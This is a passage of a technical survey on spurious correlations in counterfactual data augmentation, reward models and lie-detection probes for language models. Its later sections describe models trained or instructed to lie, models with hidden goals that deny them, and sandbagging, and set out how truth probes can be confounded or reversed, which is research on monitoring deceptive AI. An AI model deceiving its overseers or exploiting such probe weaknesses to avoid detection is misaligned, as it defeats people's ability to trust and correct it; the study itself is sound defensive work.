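But editing can introduce a nuisance of its own. Kaushik and colleagues worried that a model might recognise revised reviews and treat them differently, and BERT could tell them from originals with 77.3% accuracy. Suppose a nuisance agrees with the label in 90% of originals and 10% of revisions, so it doesn't help predict the label on its own. A model could still use it by following it in reviews that look original and reversing it in those that look revised. This rule would be right 72% of the time if the model's errors in telling originals from revisions were independent of the nuisance.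 The improvement on other websites suggests that the models did not rely mainly on such a rule. The rule is harder to learn when one editor writes both members of each pair, as GPT-4 did for StyleDistance.

#### Pairs of sentences

The second task was natural language inference, where a model predicts whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In SNLI, a standard dataset for this task, a model that sees only the hypothesis can often predict the label from the annotators' writing habits. Workers therefore rewrote each premise to fit each of the other two labels while keeping the hypothesis the same, then rewrote the hypothesis while keeping the original premise the same. Other workers checked the labels, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data.

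Revising the premise gives each hypothesis all three labels, so the hypothesis alone no longer predicts the label. A network trained on 500,000 original hypotheses, without premises, scored 69.0% on original pairs but 15.4% on pairs with revised premises. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35% on the latter. The network still scored 53.2% on pairs with revised hypotheses. The workers who wrote the new hypotheses evidently repeated many of the patterns in the original ones, so an edit is least reliable at breaking correlations that involve the words it introduces.

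With both sentences of each pair as input, BERT trained on 8,300 original pairs scored 77.8% on original pairs and 44.6% on revised premises. Replacing most of those training pairs with revised ones raised accuracy on revised premises to 64.6% and lowered accuracy on original pairs to 73.5%. Training on 500,000 original pairs gave 90.4% on original pairs but only 54.3% on revised premises, a smaller gain on revised premises than the revised pairs gave.

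### Edits that cover only part of the signal

These gains don't always carry over to other datasets. In 2020, William Huang, Haokun Liu and Samuel Bowman reported that models trained on the revised inference data generalised no better than models trained on the same amount of ordinary data, and could be less robust on difficult examples. This matters because revisions are expensive. Kaushik and colleagues paid 65 cents for each one, and their study cost $10,778 in all.

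Nitish Joshi and He He suggested in 2022 that this happens because editors change only some of the features that legitimately determine the label. Suppose film reviews express an opinion through both their adjectives and their account of the plot, and each agrees with the label in 90% of the originals. If editors always reverse the adjectives and leave the plot alone, the plot agrees with the new label in only 10% of the revisions, and therefore in 50% of the combined data. Training then teaches the model to ignore the plot, just as it teaches it to ignore "horror" and "romantic". On reviews that describe the plot without adjectives, this model could do no better than chance, while one trained on the originals could be right 90% of the time.

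In signal-only pairs, whatever the editor leaves unchanged counts as nuisance. Kaushik and colleagues' data show how hard it is to tell whether this is correct. They removed the passages that editors had changed and trained models on the rest of the original reviews. Three of their simpler models still classified 58% to 60% of complete reviews correctly. The researchers regard the remaining text as compatible with either sentiment, but some of its predictive value could come from weak evidence of the reviewer's opinion.

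Joshi and He also found that edits can strengthen existing spurious correlations. This probably happens because editors use the same few words. When Kaushik and colleagues had workers rewrite hypotheses to turn an implication into a contradiction, "no" was among the words the workers inserted most often, and negation was already a known shortcut for predicting contradiction.

The natural remedy is more varied editing. Two workers revised each film review, and the sets of words they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average and 16.2% in the longest reviews. The final dataset kept one of the two revisions, chosen at random. Keeping both would have covered more of the signal without requiring any more writing.

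*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger edits that reverse a text's sentiment but keep it similar to the original. Training on these looser counterfactuals improved sentiment classification on familiar and unfamiliar data, and in some settings it worked better than training on human revisions. Larger edits also change more of the nuisance. This is harmless if the additional changes are unrelated to the label, but an automatic editor may make changes that are related to it.

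### Editors that guess the context

Suppose an image model is given a close-up of a cow, with almost no background visible, and has to replace the cow with a penguin and widen the view. The model must fill in a background, and it will most likely add snow. The edit then changes both the signal (the animal) and the nuisance (the background), and produces another picture of a penguin on snow, a combination that is already too common.

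*Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, 2022) proves that training on counterfactuals may fail to make a model invariant if the editor that produces them guesses the most likely context of each input. It also describes a language task where a classifier trained this way is not robust.

Suppose the nuisance agrees with the label in 90% of the originals, and the editor changes the signal, and so the label, in a copy of each. In a fraction g of the copies, the editor also guesses the nuisance, setting it to the value most common with the new label. The nuisance then agrees with the label in 50% + 45% · g of the combined data. If the editor guesses in half of the copies, agreement is still 72.5%. If it guesses in all of them, agreement rises to 95%, so the augmented data are worse than the originals.

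The developer can avoid guessing by specifying the nuisance, for example by asking for a penguin on grass, or by choosing the background at random for each request. To check the result, the developer needs a classifier for the nuisance. If the edits changed only the signal, the nuisance should match the new label in 10% of the copies. A much higher figure means that the editor has been adding the background that usually goes with the new label.

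### Reward models

Reward models learn from pairs of responses in which people preferred one. Longer or better-formatted responses may win more often in the data, so a reward model can come to reward length, formatting or flattery for its own sake. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that specifies the signal instead, because nobody can list every such nuisance.

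A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists five qualities that matter for a given question, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. It then rewrites a rejected response to improve one quality, or a preferred response to worsen one, with as few other changes as possible. Each signal-only pair consists of a rewrite and its original, with the better version as the preferred response.

Such edits rarely change the signal alone, since a more complete answer is usually longer. Suppose a reward model scores responses by a · quality + b · length. If the better response in a pair is one unit higher in both quality and length, the model ranks the pair correctly whenever a + b is positive, even if it rewards only length.

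Crome therefore adds tie-labelled pairs. It takes two responses to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them equally good. Neither response answers the new question, so both have no relevant quality, and the tie requires b = 0. If Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), the loss is −ln σ(Δ) for a pair with a preferred response and

−½ [ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)]

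for a tie, which is smallest when Δ = 0.

Even with the ties, a model could satisfy every pair while rewarding length only in responses that are relevant to the question. Srivastava and colleagues themselves describe the ties as teaching the model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant. To address this, they also tried making ties by rewriting a worse response to match the content of a better one while keeping the worse one's style. These ties gave the best results on reworded inputs, but the rewrites did not match the content perfectly, and ties that used unrelated questions worked better on the standard benchmark.

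#### Filtering and results

Crome generates about ten times as many rewritten pairs as original ones. A reward model trained on the original data then scores them, and Crome keeps a pair only if the predicted probability differs from the label by more than 0.2. For a tie, this means the model must give one of the responses more than a 70% chance of being preferred. The filter concentrates training on pairs that the old model gets wrong or predicts with low confidence, but it doesn't check whether the edit worked. If a rewrite failed to improve the response, the pair would often pass, because the old model's correct prediction would differ from the wrong label. Such errors have to be caught by separate checks, including prompts that ask a language model to verify the attributes.

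The researchers trained reward models based on Gemma-2-9B on about 60,000 original preference pairs and the additional data. They compared Crome with RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs containing responses to other questions. RewardBench tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher, and reWordBench repeats the test after changes that should not matter, such as paraphrases or added punctuation. In this comparison, the reward model sees both responses together:

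| Test | Standard | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out original data | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench, average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

Crome would have ranked last on held-out data from the original source, because those data contain the same correlations as the training set. The improvement was smaller for reward models that score each response separately. Their RewardBench average rose from 83.5% with RRM to 85.5% with Crome, while accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 69.2% to 65.8%.

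At least half of Crome's lead over RRM also seems to depend on the quality of the edits. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B wrote them, the method still worked, but its lead shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench.

They also prove that, for an idealised reward model, the error depends mainly on the number of relevant qualities and only logarithmically on the number of nuisances. The proof assumes that changing a quality never changes a nuisance, which is false when making an answer more complete also makes it longer.

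#### Splitting the representation instead

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) create no new pairs in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's internal representation into a 128-coordinate part that determines the reward and a 512-coordinate part for everything else. A decoder must be able to reconstruct the original representation from the two parts together, and a penalty limits the information in each. A classifier also tries to predict the preferred response from the larger part, and reversed gradients, as in domain-adversarial training, train the network to prevent this.

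To test the method, the researchers inserted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. When only one response in a pair had the phrase, it was therefore the preferred one 94% of the time. In the test data, they inserted it before 30% of responses regardless of quality. The table shows accuracy on dialogue data from the same source, compared with models trained and tested without the phrase:

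| Reward model | Without the phrase | With the phrase | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 59.2% | −11.4 |
| GoalRM (contrastive training) | 71.1% | 62.2% | −8.9 |
| InfoRM (a single bottleneck) | 70.8% | 66.8% | −4.0 |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% | −1.7 |

In 42% of the test pairs, only one response has the phrase. If the standard model always chose that response and judged the remaining pairs as well as before, it would score about 62%. It actually scored lower, so it must also have become worse at judging responses in other ways. On four other dialogue datasets, the standard model dropped by an average of 5.8 points and CausalRM by 1.1.

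CausalRM also did better than two methods that needed the nuisance specified in advance, one of which used the kind of independence penalty that Wang and colleagues used for reward models. Those two methods scored 66.7% and 67.1% with the phrase. On mathematical solutions, CausalRM's rewards were more invariant to length than other models' rewards and more sensitive to changes in the final answer.

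Why the method works is less clear. The reversed gradients remove information about preferences from the part that doesn't affect the reward, but they don't directly remove the phrase from the part that determines it. Only the information penalty can do that, and a bottleneck doesn't favor discarding a nuisance that predicts the label this well. Yang and colleagues prove that the relevant part can be identified under certain conditions, but acknowledge that recovering true causes from preference data alone remains an open problem. Crome's pairs add the missing evidence if the edits are right. The two methods' results come from different base models and benchmarks, so they don't show which is more effective.

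### Checking generated images

The guessing problem also occurs in image editing. In CelebA, blond hair is correlated with being female and wearing heavy makeup. An editor that changes a photograph in whatever direction most affects a hair-colour classifier can therefore also change the person's apparent gender.

Bender and colleagues, who found that a classifier of railway cars relied on the tracks, use a method that edits one component at a time. A frozen vision model turns an image into a vector r(x), and a dictionary supplies directions in that space, each meant to stand for one feature. The edit is

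r′ = r(x) + δ · v,

where v is one direction and δ keeps the feature within the range found in real images. A generative model then turns r′ back into a picture.

An edit counts as evidence about the classifier only if tests on the finished picture show that it changed both the intended component and the real classifier's prediction. For the railway tracks, 40 edits passed. An edit that passes could also have changed another feature, so a person still has to compare the pictures before and after.

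A person who looks at the pictures can also correct misleading names. Software had labelled two directions "bin" and "travelling", which sound irrelevant to railway cars, but edits along them changed the body of the car, so they were part of the signal. The direction labelled "tracks" represented a central view down a receding track rather than rails anywhere in the picture. The person judges each direction once instead of judging every image, and the edits along directions marked as nuisances become training data to repair the classifier.

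## Truth and lie detection probes in language models

A probe is a small readout trained on a frozen model's activations, so its training data can confound it, as with an image classifier or a reward model. Lie detection probes are especially prone to this problem because, in many datasets of true and false answers, the true answers are also more likely and follow the model's instructions. A probe can therefore fit the labels without measuring truth.

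### Fitting a truth probe

To fit a truth probe, researchers run a language model on statements whose truth they know, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and "The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa". For each statement x, they record r(x), the model's internal vector at one layer and one token, often the last. They then choose a weight vector w and a constant b, usually by logistic regression, so that

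f(x) = w · r(x) + b

is high for true statements and low for false ones. A simpler method uses the average vector for true statements minus the average for false ones as w. Scoring a new answer then takes a single dot product, and the probe might catch a lie that leaves no trace in the text.

The signal s is whether the statement is true. A probe's high score on held-out statements shows that f(x) tracks something that agrees with s in similar data, but that something may not be s. Similarly, when shape and colour always match, a network's accuracy doesn't show which one it uses.

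In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave an early warning against reading too much into a probe's accuracy. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags were random, a probe could learn them only by memorising each word's tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe could evidently memorise more, so its accuracy on parts of speech is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

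Control tasks with random labels expose memorisation but can miss confounding. A linear probe that reads obedience instead of truth could still do well on truth and badly on random labels, as a good probe should. Ruling out a particular nuisance variable requires a control that targets it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. The control probes learn from labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they measured more than position.

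### False answers given in character

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examines what existing lie detectors measure, using 8,916 answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters whose beliefs conflict with the facts, such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as the default assistant with no incentive to lie. A model playing a conspiracy theorist who denies the Moon landing is therefore counted as lying, even if the denial suits the character.

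If each answer keeps the system prompt that produced it, a probe can predict the label from the prompt alone, because every true answer follows "You are a helpful assistant" and every false one follows a description of a character. The researchers therefore added a shared-persona condition, which places both answers after the character's prompt. For example, the "staunch conspiracy theorist" says either that the moon landing was real or that the government filmed it in Hollywood, so a probe must use something other than the prompt to distinguish the two answers.

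The shared prompt also reverses two other correlations, since the true answer is now out of character and less likely than the false one. To study such confounders separately, the researchers built three sets in which truth is anti-correlated with one of them:

- **Likelihood.** The model sees a quiz in which wrong answers earn points and nearly all its previous answers were wrong. A wrong answer to the next question is then far more probable than the right one.
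- **Persona belief.** The system prompt describes Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The model plays Nora but is free to contradict her, so the true answer, 42, disagrees with the persona without breaking an instruction.
- **Instruction compliance.** The system prompt requires a number in square brackets, and the question is 7 + 6. The true answer appears as (13) and the false one as [11].

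They tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and a new probe of their own. The probes differ mainly in their training data, which the first column describes. The scores are AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data | Own prompt | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
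| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest or untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a motive to lie or not | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
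| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The Did-You-Lie probe falls the most under the shared prompt, from 0.901 to 0.328. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) introduced it in *Did you lie?*. The question "Did you lie?" follows each answer, and the probe reads the activations at the model's yes or no.

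Inserted text alone does not explain why the probes fail under the character's prompt, where the model did not write the true answer. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this by placing both answers after the assistant's prompt instead, where the model would not have written the false answer. The Did-You-Lie probe then scored 0.991. In this version, however, all the confounders favour the true answer.

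On the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes score below chance. The exception scores 0.956, but it ranks true and false answers in nearly reverse order on two of the other tests, so it probably fails in the same way with its sign reversed.

However, compliance does not neatly explain the drop under the shared prompt. The probe with the lowest compliance score (0.032) has the highest shared-persona score of the earlier probes (0.901). Obeying a formatting rule, which is a narrow kind of instruction, may produce different activations from staying in character.

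### Adding questions whose instructed answer is false

The new probe is trained on plain statements in a chat and on questions that the model is instructed to answer falsely. For example, the system prompt might say to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes this exchange with each answer, labeling "Yes" as true and "No" as false. In all three models, the instructed false answer had more than 99% of the combined probability of the two answers.

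These questions make up a third of the training data. If a true statement counts as complying with a request to state a fact, compliance still matches truth in the other two thirds, so adding the questions weakens the correlation without removing it. That can be enough to separate the two, because truth determines every label and a probe that tracks compliance instead would misclassify a third of the data.

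The new probe's perfect scores on the three confounder sets are unsurprising, since its designers chose the training data to remove those confounders. Its score of 0.976 under the shared prompt is better evidence, because its training data contain only cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, not characters. But the added questions account for only part of that score. The probe for plain statements scored 0.607 under the same prompt. Reading the activations at the token that ends the model's turn raised the score to 0.898. Placing the statements in a chat then lowered it slightly to 0.885, and adding the new questions raised it to about 0.975. On compliance, though, nearly all the improvement came from the questions.

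They mattered more for Gemma 4. Under the shared prompt, the probe trained on the same statements in a chat scored 0.215, while the new probe scored 0.988. On Gemma 3, the new probe scored 0.900, slightly below the 0.934 of the probe trained on answers that repeat or contradict the prompt. The new probe scored lowest on fictional characters, such as 0.693 for a wizard from the world of Harry Potter on Gemma 3 under the shared prompt.

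Other confounders must remain. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990 on the three confounder sets, and 1.000 when each answer kept its own prompt, but only 0.171 under the shared prompt. The model may answer "Did you lie?" from the character's point of view, in which a conspiracy theorist who calls the landing real has lied. The set about Nora might miss this because its prompt describes her opinion without asking the model to share it.

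An earlier study, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), found truth probes less easily misled by role-play. It scored falsehoods that historical figures would have believed, such as that light travels through an aether, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to speak as these figures raised the scores of these falsehoods by only 0.05. Fine-tuning models to be broadly misaligned raised the scores of falsehoods about historical evils by 0.28. Von Klinski and colleagues object that the statements came from the user rather than the model, although Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results with the statements in the model's own turn. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on plain statements and accept that such probes may track something related to truth,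 such as how likely a statement is to appear, rather than truth itself.

### Perfect aliasing

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a case in which truth and a nuisance agree on every training example. The system prompt tells a model a secret bit s, and a speaker who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The task prescribes a truthful answer to allies and a false one to rivals, so the prescribed answer z is s with allies and 1 − s with rivals. Each trial draws a new code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, to keep the prescribed answer separate from the letter the model outputs.

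If a researcher fits one probe to s and another to z, using only ally trials, the two sets of labels are identical and so are the probes. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. On rival trials, the positives for s are the negatives for z, and exchanging positives and negatives turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a. The two scores of the one probe therefore satisfy

AUROC for z = 1 − AUROC for s.

Every true answer in the compliance set breaks the rule, so by the same arithmetic, a score of 0.032 for truth is a score of 0.968 for compliance.

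A simple representation shows how a probe can end up reversed even though the truth is perfectly readable. Let s and z now take the values 1 and −1, and let r(x) = (u·s, v·z). On ally trials s = z, and a linear probe that favours small weights gives the two coordinates weights proportional to u and v. On rival trials z = −s, so the score is proportional to

u²s − v²s = (u² − v²)s.

The probe ranks every rival trial correctly if u is larger than v, but ranks them all in reverse if v is larger, even though the first coordinate still encodes the truth. Fitting the probe on both kinds of trial removes the ambiguity, because only the first coordinate then matches s on every trial.

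Jayabahu's measurements at the final layer include both outcomes. Some models learned to deceive rivals through rewards, and others received an instruction to do so:

| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC for truth, fitted on ally trials | AUROC for truth, fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
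| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, gave all rivals the same answer | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, gave all rivals the same answer | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The first row averages three training runs. The mixed fit recovered the truth from the same activations, so the score of 0.006 does not mean that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. In the last two rows, the ally-fitted probe followed the truth fairly well. The identity between the two scores cannot be used to predict which label a probe will follow, and Jayabahu found that neither the rate of deception nor the model's confidence predicted this across models.

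Refitting a probe for each condition can create apparent differences in the same way. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. For one version, a probe fitted on its ally trials scored 0.080 on its rival trials, while a probe fitted on a reference version scored 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both were perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials. Reusing an existing probe is not always safer, since probes fitted on stated bits scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit.

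The mixed fit's advantage cannot be attributed to decorrelation alone, because the mixed fit used 700 examples and the ally-only fit used about 350. The mixed fit also requires rival trials with known answers, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may not have. The whole study used one game with single-token answers. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe might be reading a retained copy of the prompt.

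To test whether the probe was simply copying a token, Jayabahu made the model work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. On an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed-fit probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. This suggests that the probe was not simply copying, but no model deceived reliably in this version of the test.

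A probe can also read information that the model doesn't use. Adding the mixed-fit direction to the activations of the rewarded Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths and layers tested. In an instructed model, the ally-fitted direction changed answers more than the mixed-fit direction did, though it measured truth less well.

Lie detectors trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions face a milder form of aliasing. Let d₀ be the rate at which a model lies when told to be honest, and d₁ the rate when told to deceive. With equal numbers of each instruction, the label "told to deceive" agrees with "lied" at a rate of

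½[(1 − d₀) + d₁].

Suppose a model lies 5% of the time under one instruction and 80% of the time when instructed to lie. If the two instructions are used equally often, the label for lying matches the label for being instructed to lie in 87.5% of cases. The better the model follows instructions, the harder it is to use the data to distinguish lying from being instructed to lie.

### Lies and honest answers in the same words

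The same sentence can be an honest answer or a lie. In one dataset from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies by language models, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, though it has been shown to know it. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Lies* that checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without using activations, separates Llama 3.3 70B's lies from its honest answers with an AUROC of 0.916.

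They tested role-play directions, each computed as the difference between a model's average activations in deceptive and honest roles. The direction from roles that falsely deny knowing something flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest claims to know, so it evidently measured the wording of a denial. They then kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. On these, their three main role-play directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721, below the 0.733 at the upper end of the middle 95% of scores from 1,000 random directions.

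To measure knowledge, Al Zami and colleagues compared activations on questions the model could answer with activations on questions nobody could answer, and followed every question with the same scripted denials. The resulting direction scored 0.793 on the identical replies. It beat the random range clearly on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where only 34 lies were available. The replies still answer different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the question.

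Two of their results fit the diagnosis less well. On Mistral, one of the role-play directions did distinguish identical denials, scoring 0.784, above the random range's upper end of 0.755. On Llama, an ordinary probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions scored 0.779, statistically indistinguishable from the knowledge direction. A probe trained on confounded data can therefore still carry information about lying once the confounder is fixed.

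### Other explanations for poor transfer

A probe may also fail because there is more than one kind of truth to find. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The probes transferred well across these kinds but scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that activations contain both general and domain-specific truth directions, and that a probe trained on one domain can pick up a mixture of them.

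They also found that a weighted cosine between two probes almost perfectly predicts how well one works on the other's data (R² = 0.98). For weight vectors a and b, it is

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the close relationship is less surprising than it looks. It shows when probes agree, but not whether they agree about truth or about a nuisance.

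One of their datasets shows that researchers can also disagree about the signal. When the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie, because the user expects a false one. Von Klinski and colleagues would count it as honest, so a probe that tracks factual truth perfectly would pass their test and fail Ying and colleagues' test.

In either account, the activations can contain the useful information even when the probe's direction is poor. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play lies by Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on reports about insider trading, where it scored 0.706. They then split the activations into principal components, the directions along which the training data vary most, and had a language model judge which of them described something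 general about deception. A probe restricted to 19 such components scored 0.881. On deliberate underperformance in tests, the same restriction raised the score only from 0.606 to 0.662, although a probe trained on that data reached 0.869.

Wrong labels can also produce low probe scores. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to conceal something, and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. One model trained to believe secretly that its user was female still assumed a male user 23% of the time in tasks such as translation, where grammar can depend on gender. Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs appeared in their written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. The Did-You-Lie probe's AUROC still fell from 0.87 on prompted lies to 0.75 on these models, so wrong labels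 don't fully explain the low scores.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the strongest results against a pessimistic reading in *Telling FIBS*. They built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, with equal numbers of each label, and trained probes on up to 152,980 of them. In most transcripts, a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" follows an earlier answer. Honest and dishonest answers are each paired with both "Yes" and "No" replies, as in a crossed design, so neither the reply nor the honesty of the earlier answer predicts the label by itself. In nearly all of the training data, the transcript or common knowledge reveals the lie.

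The probes nevertheless worked on lies that cannot be identified from the transcript alone. In one test, two fine-tuned models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it, and a probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight models with hidden goals, the AUROC for separating denials of real goals from denials of absent ones ranged from 0.63 to 0.997. Using the model's own preference for admitting or denying a lie worked about as well on average. These probes differed from earlier ones in the size, variety and balance of their training data, and some also had far more parameters, so the result does not show how much balance alone contributed.

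The probe's results still depended on the model's persona. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider, behave normally with free users, and deny the goal when asked. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free users. The researchers suggest that the persona for free users may not "believe" it has the goal. If so, the probe measured what the active persona believed, whereas von Klinski and colleagues want a probe that measures what the default assistant believes.

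More varied training data do not always help. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), combining fabrication, exaggeration and omission did not automatically make lies easier to detect, and none of the three was consistently the best training data. Al Zami and colleagues extended their role-play from 30 questions to 150, and training on the new kinds of question worked no better than training on the same number of questions in the original form. This would be expected if the added examples repeat the old correlation. For example, if the liars in every new scenario are also following instructions, a probe can still fit all the labels by detecting obedience instead of lying.
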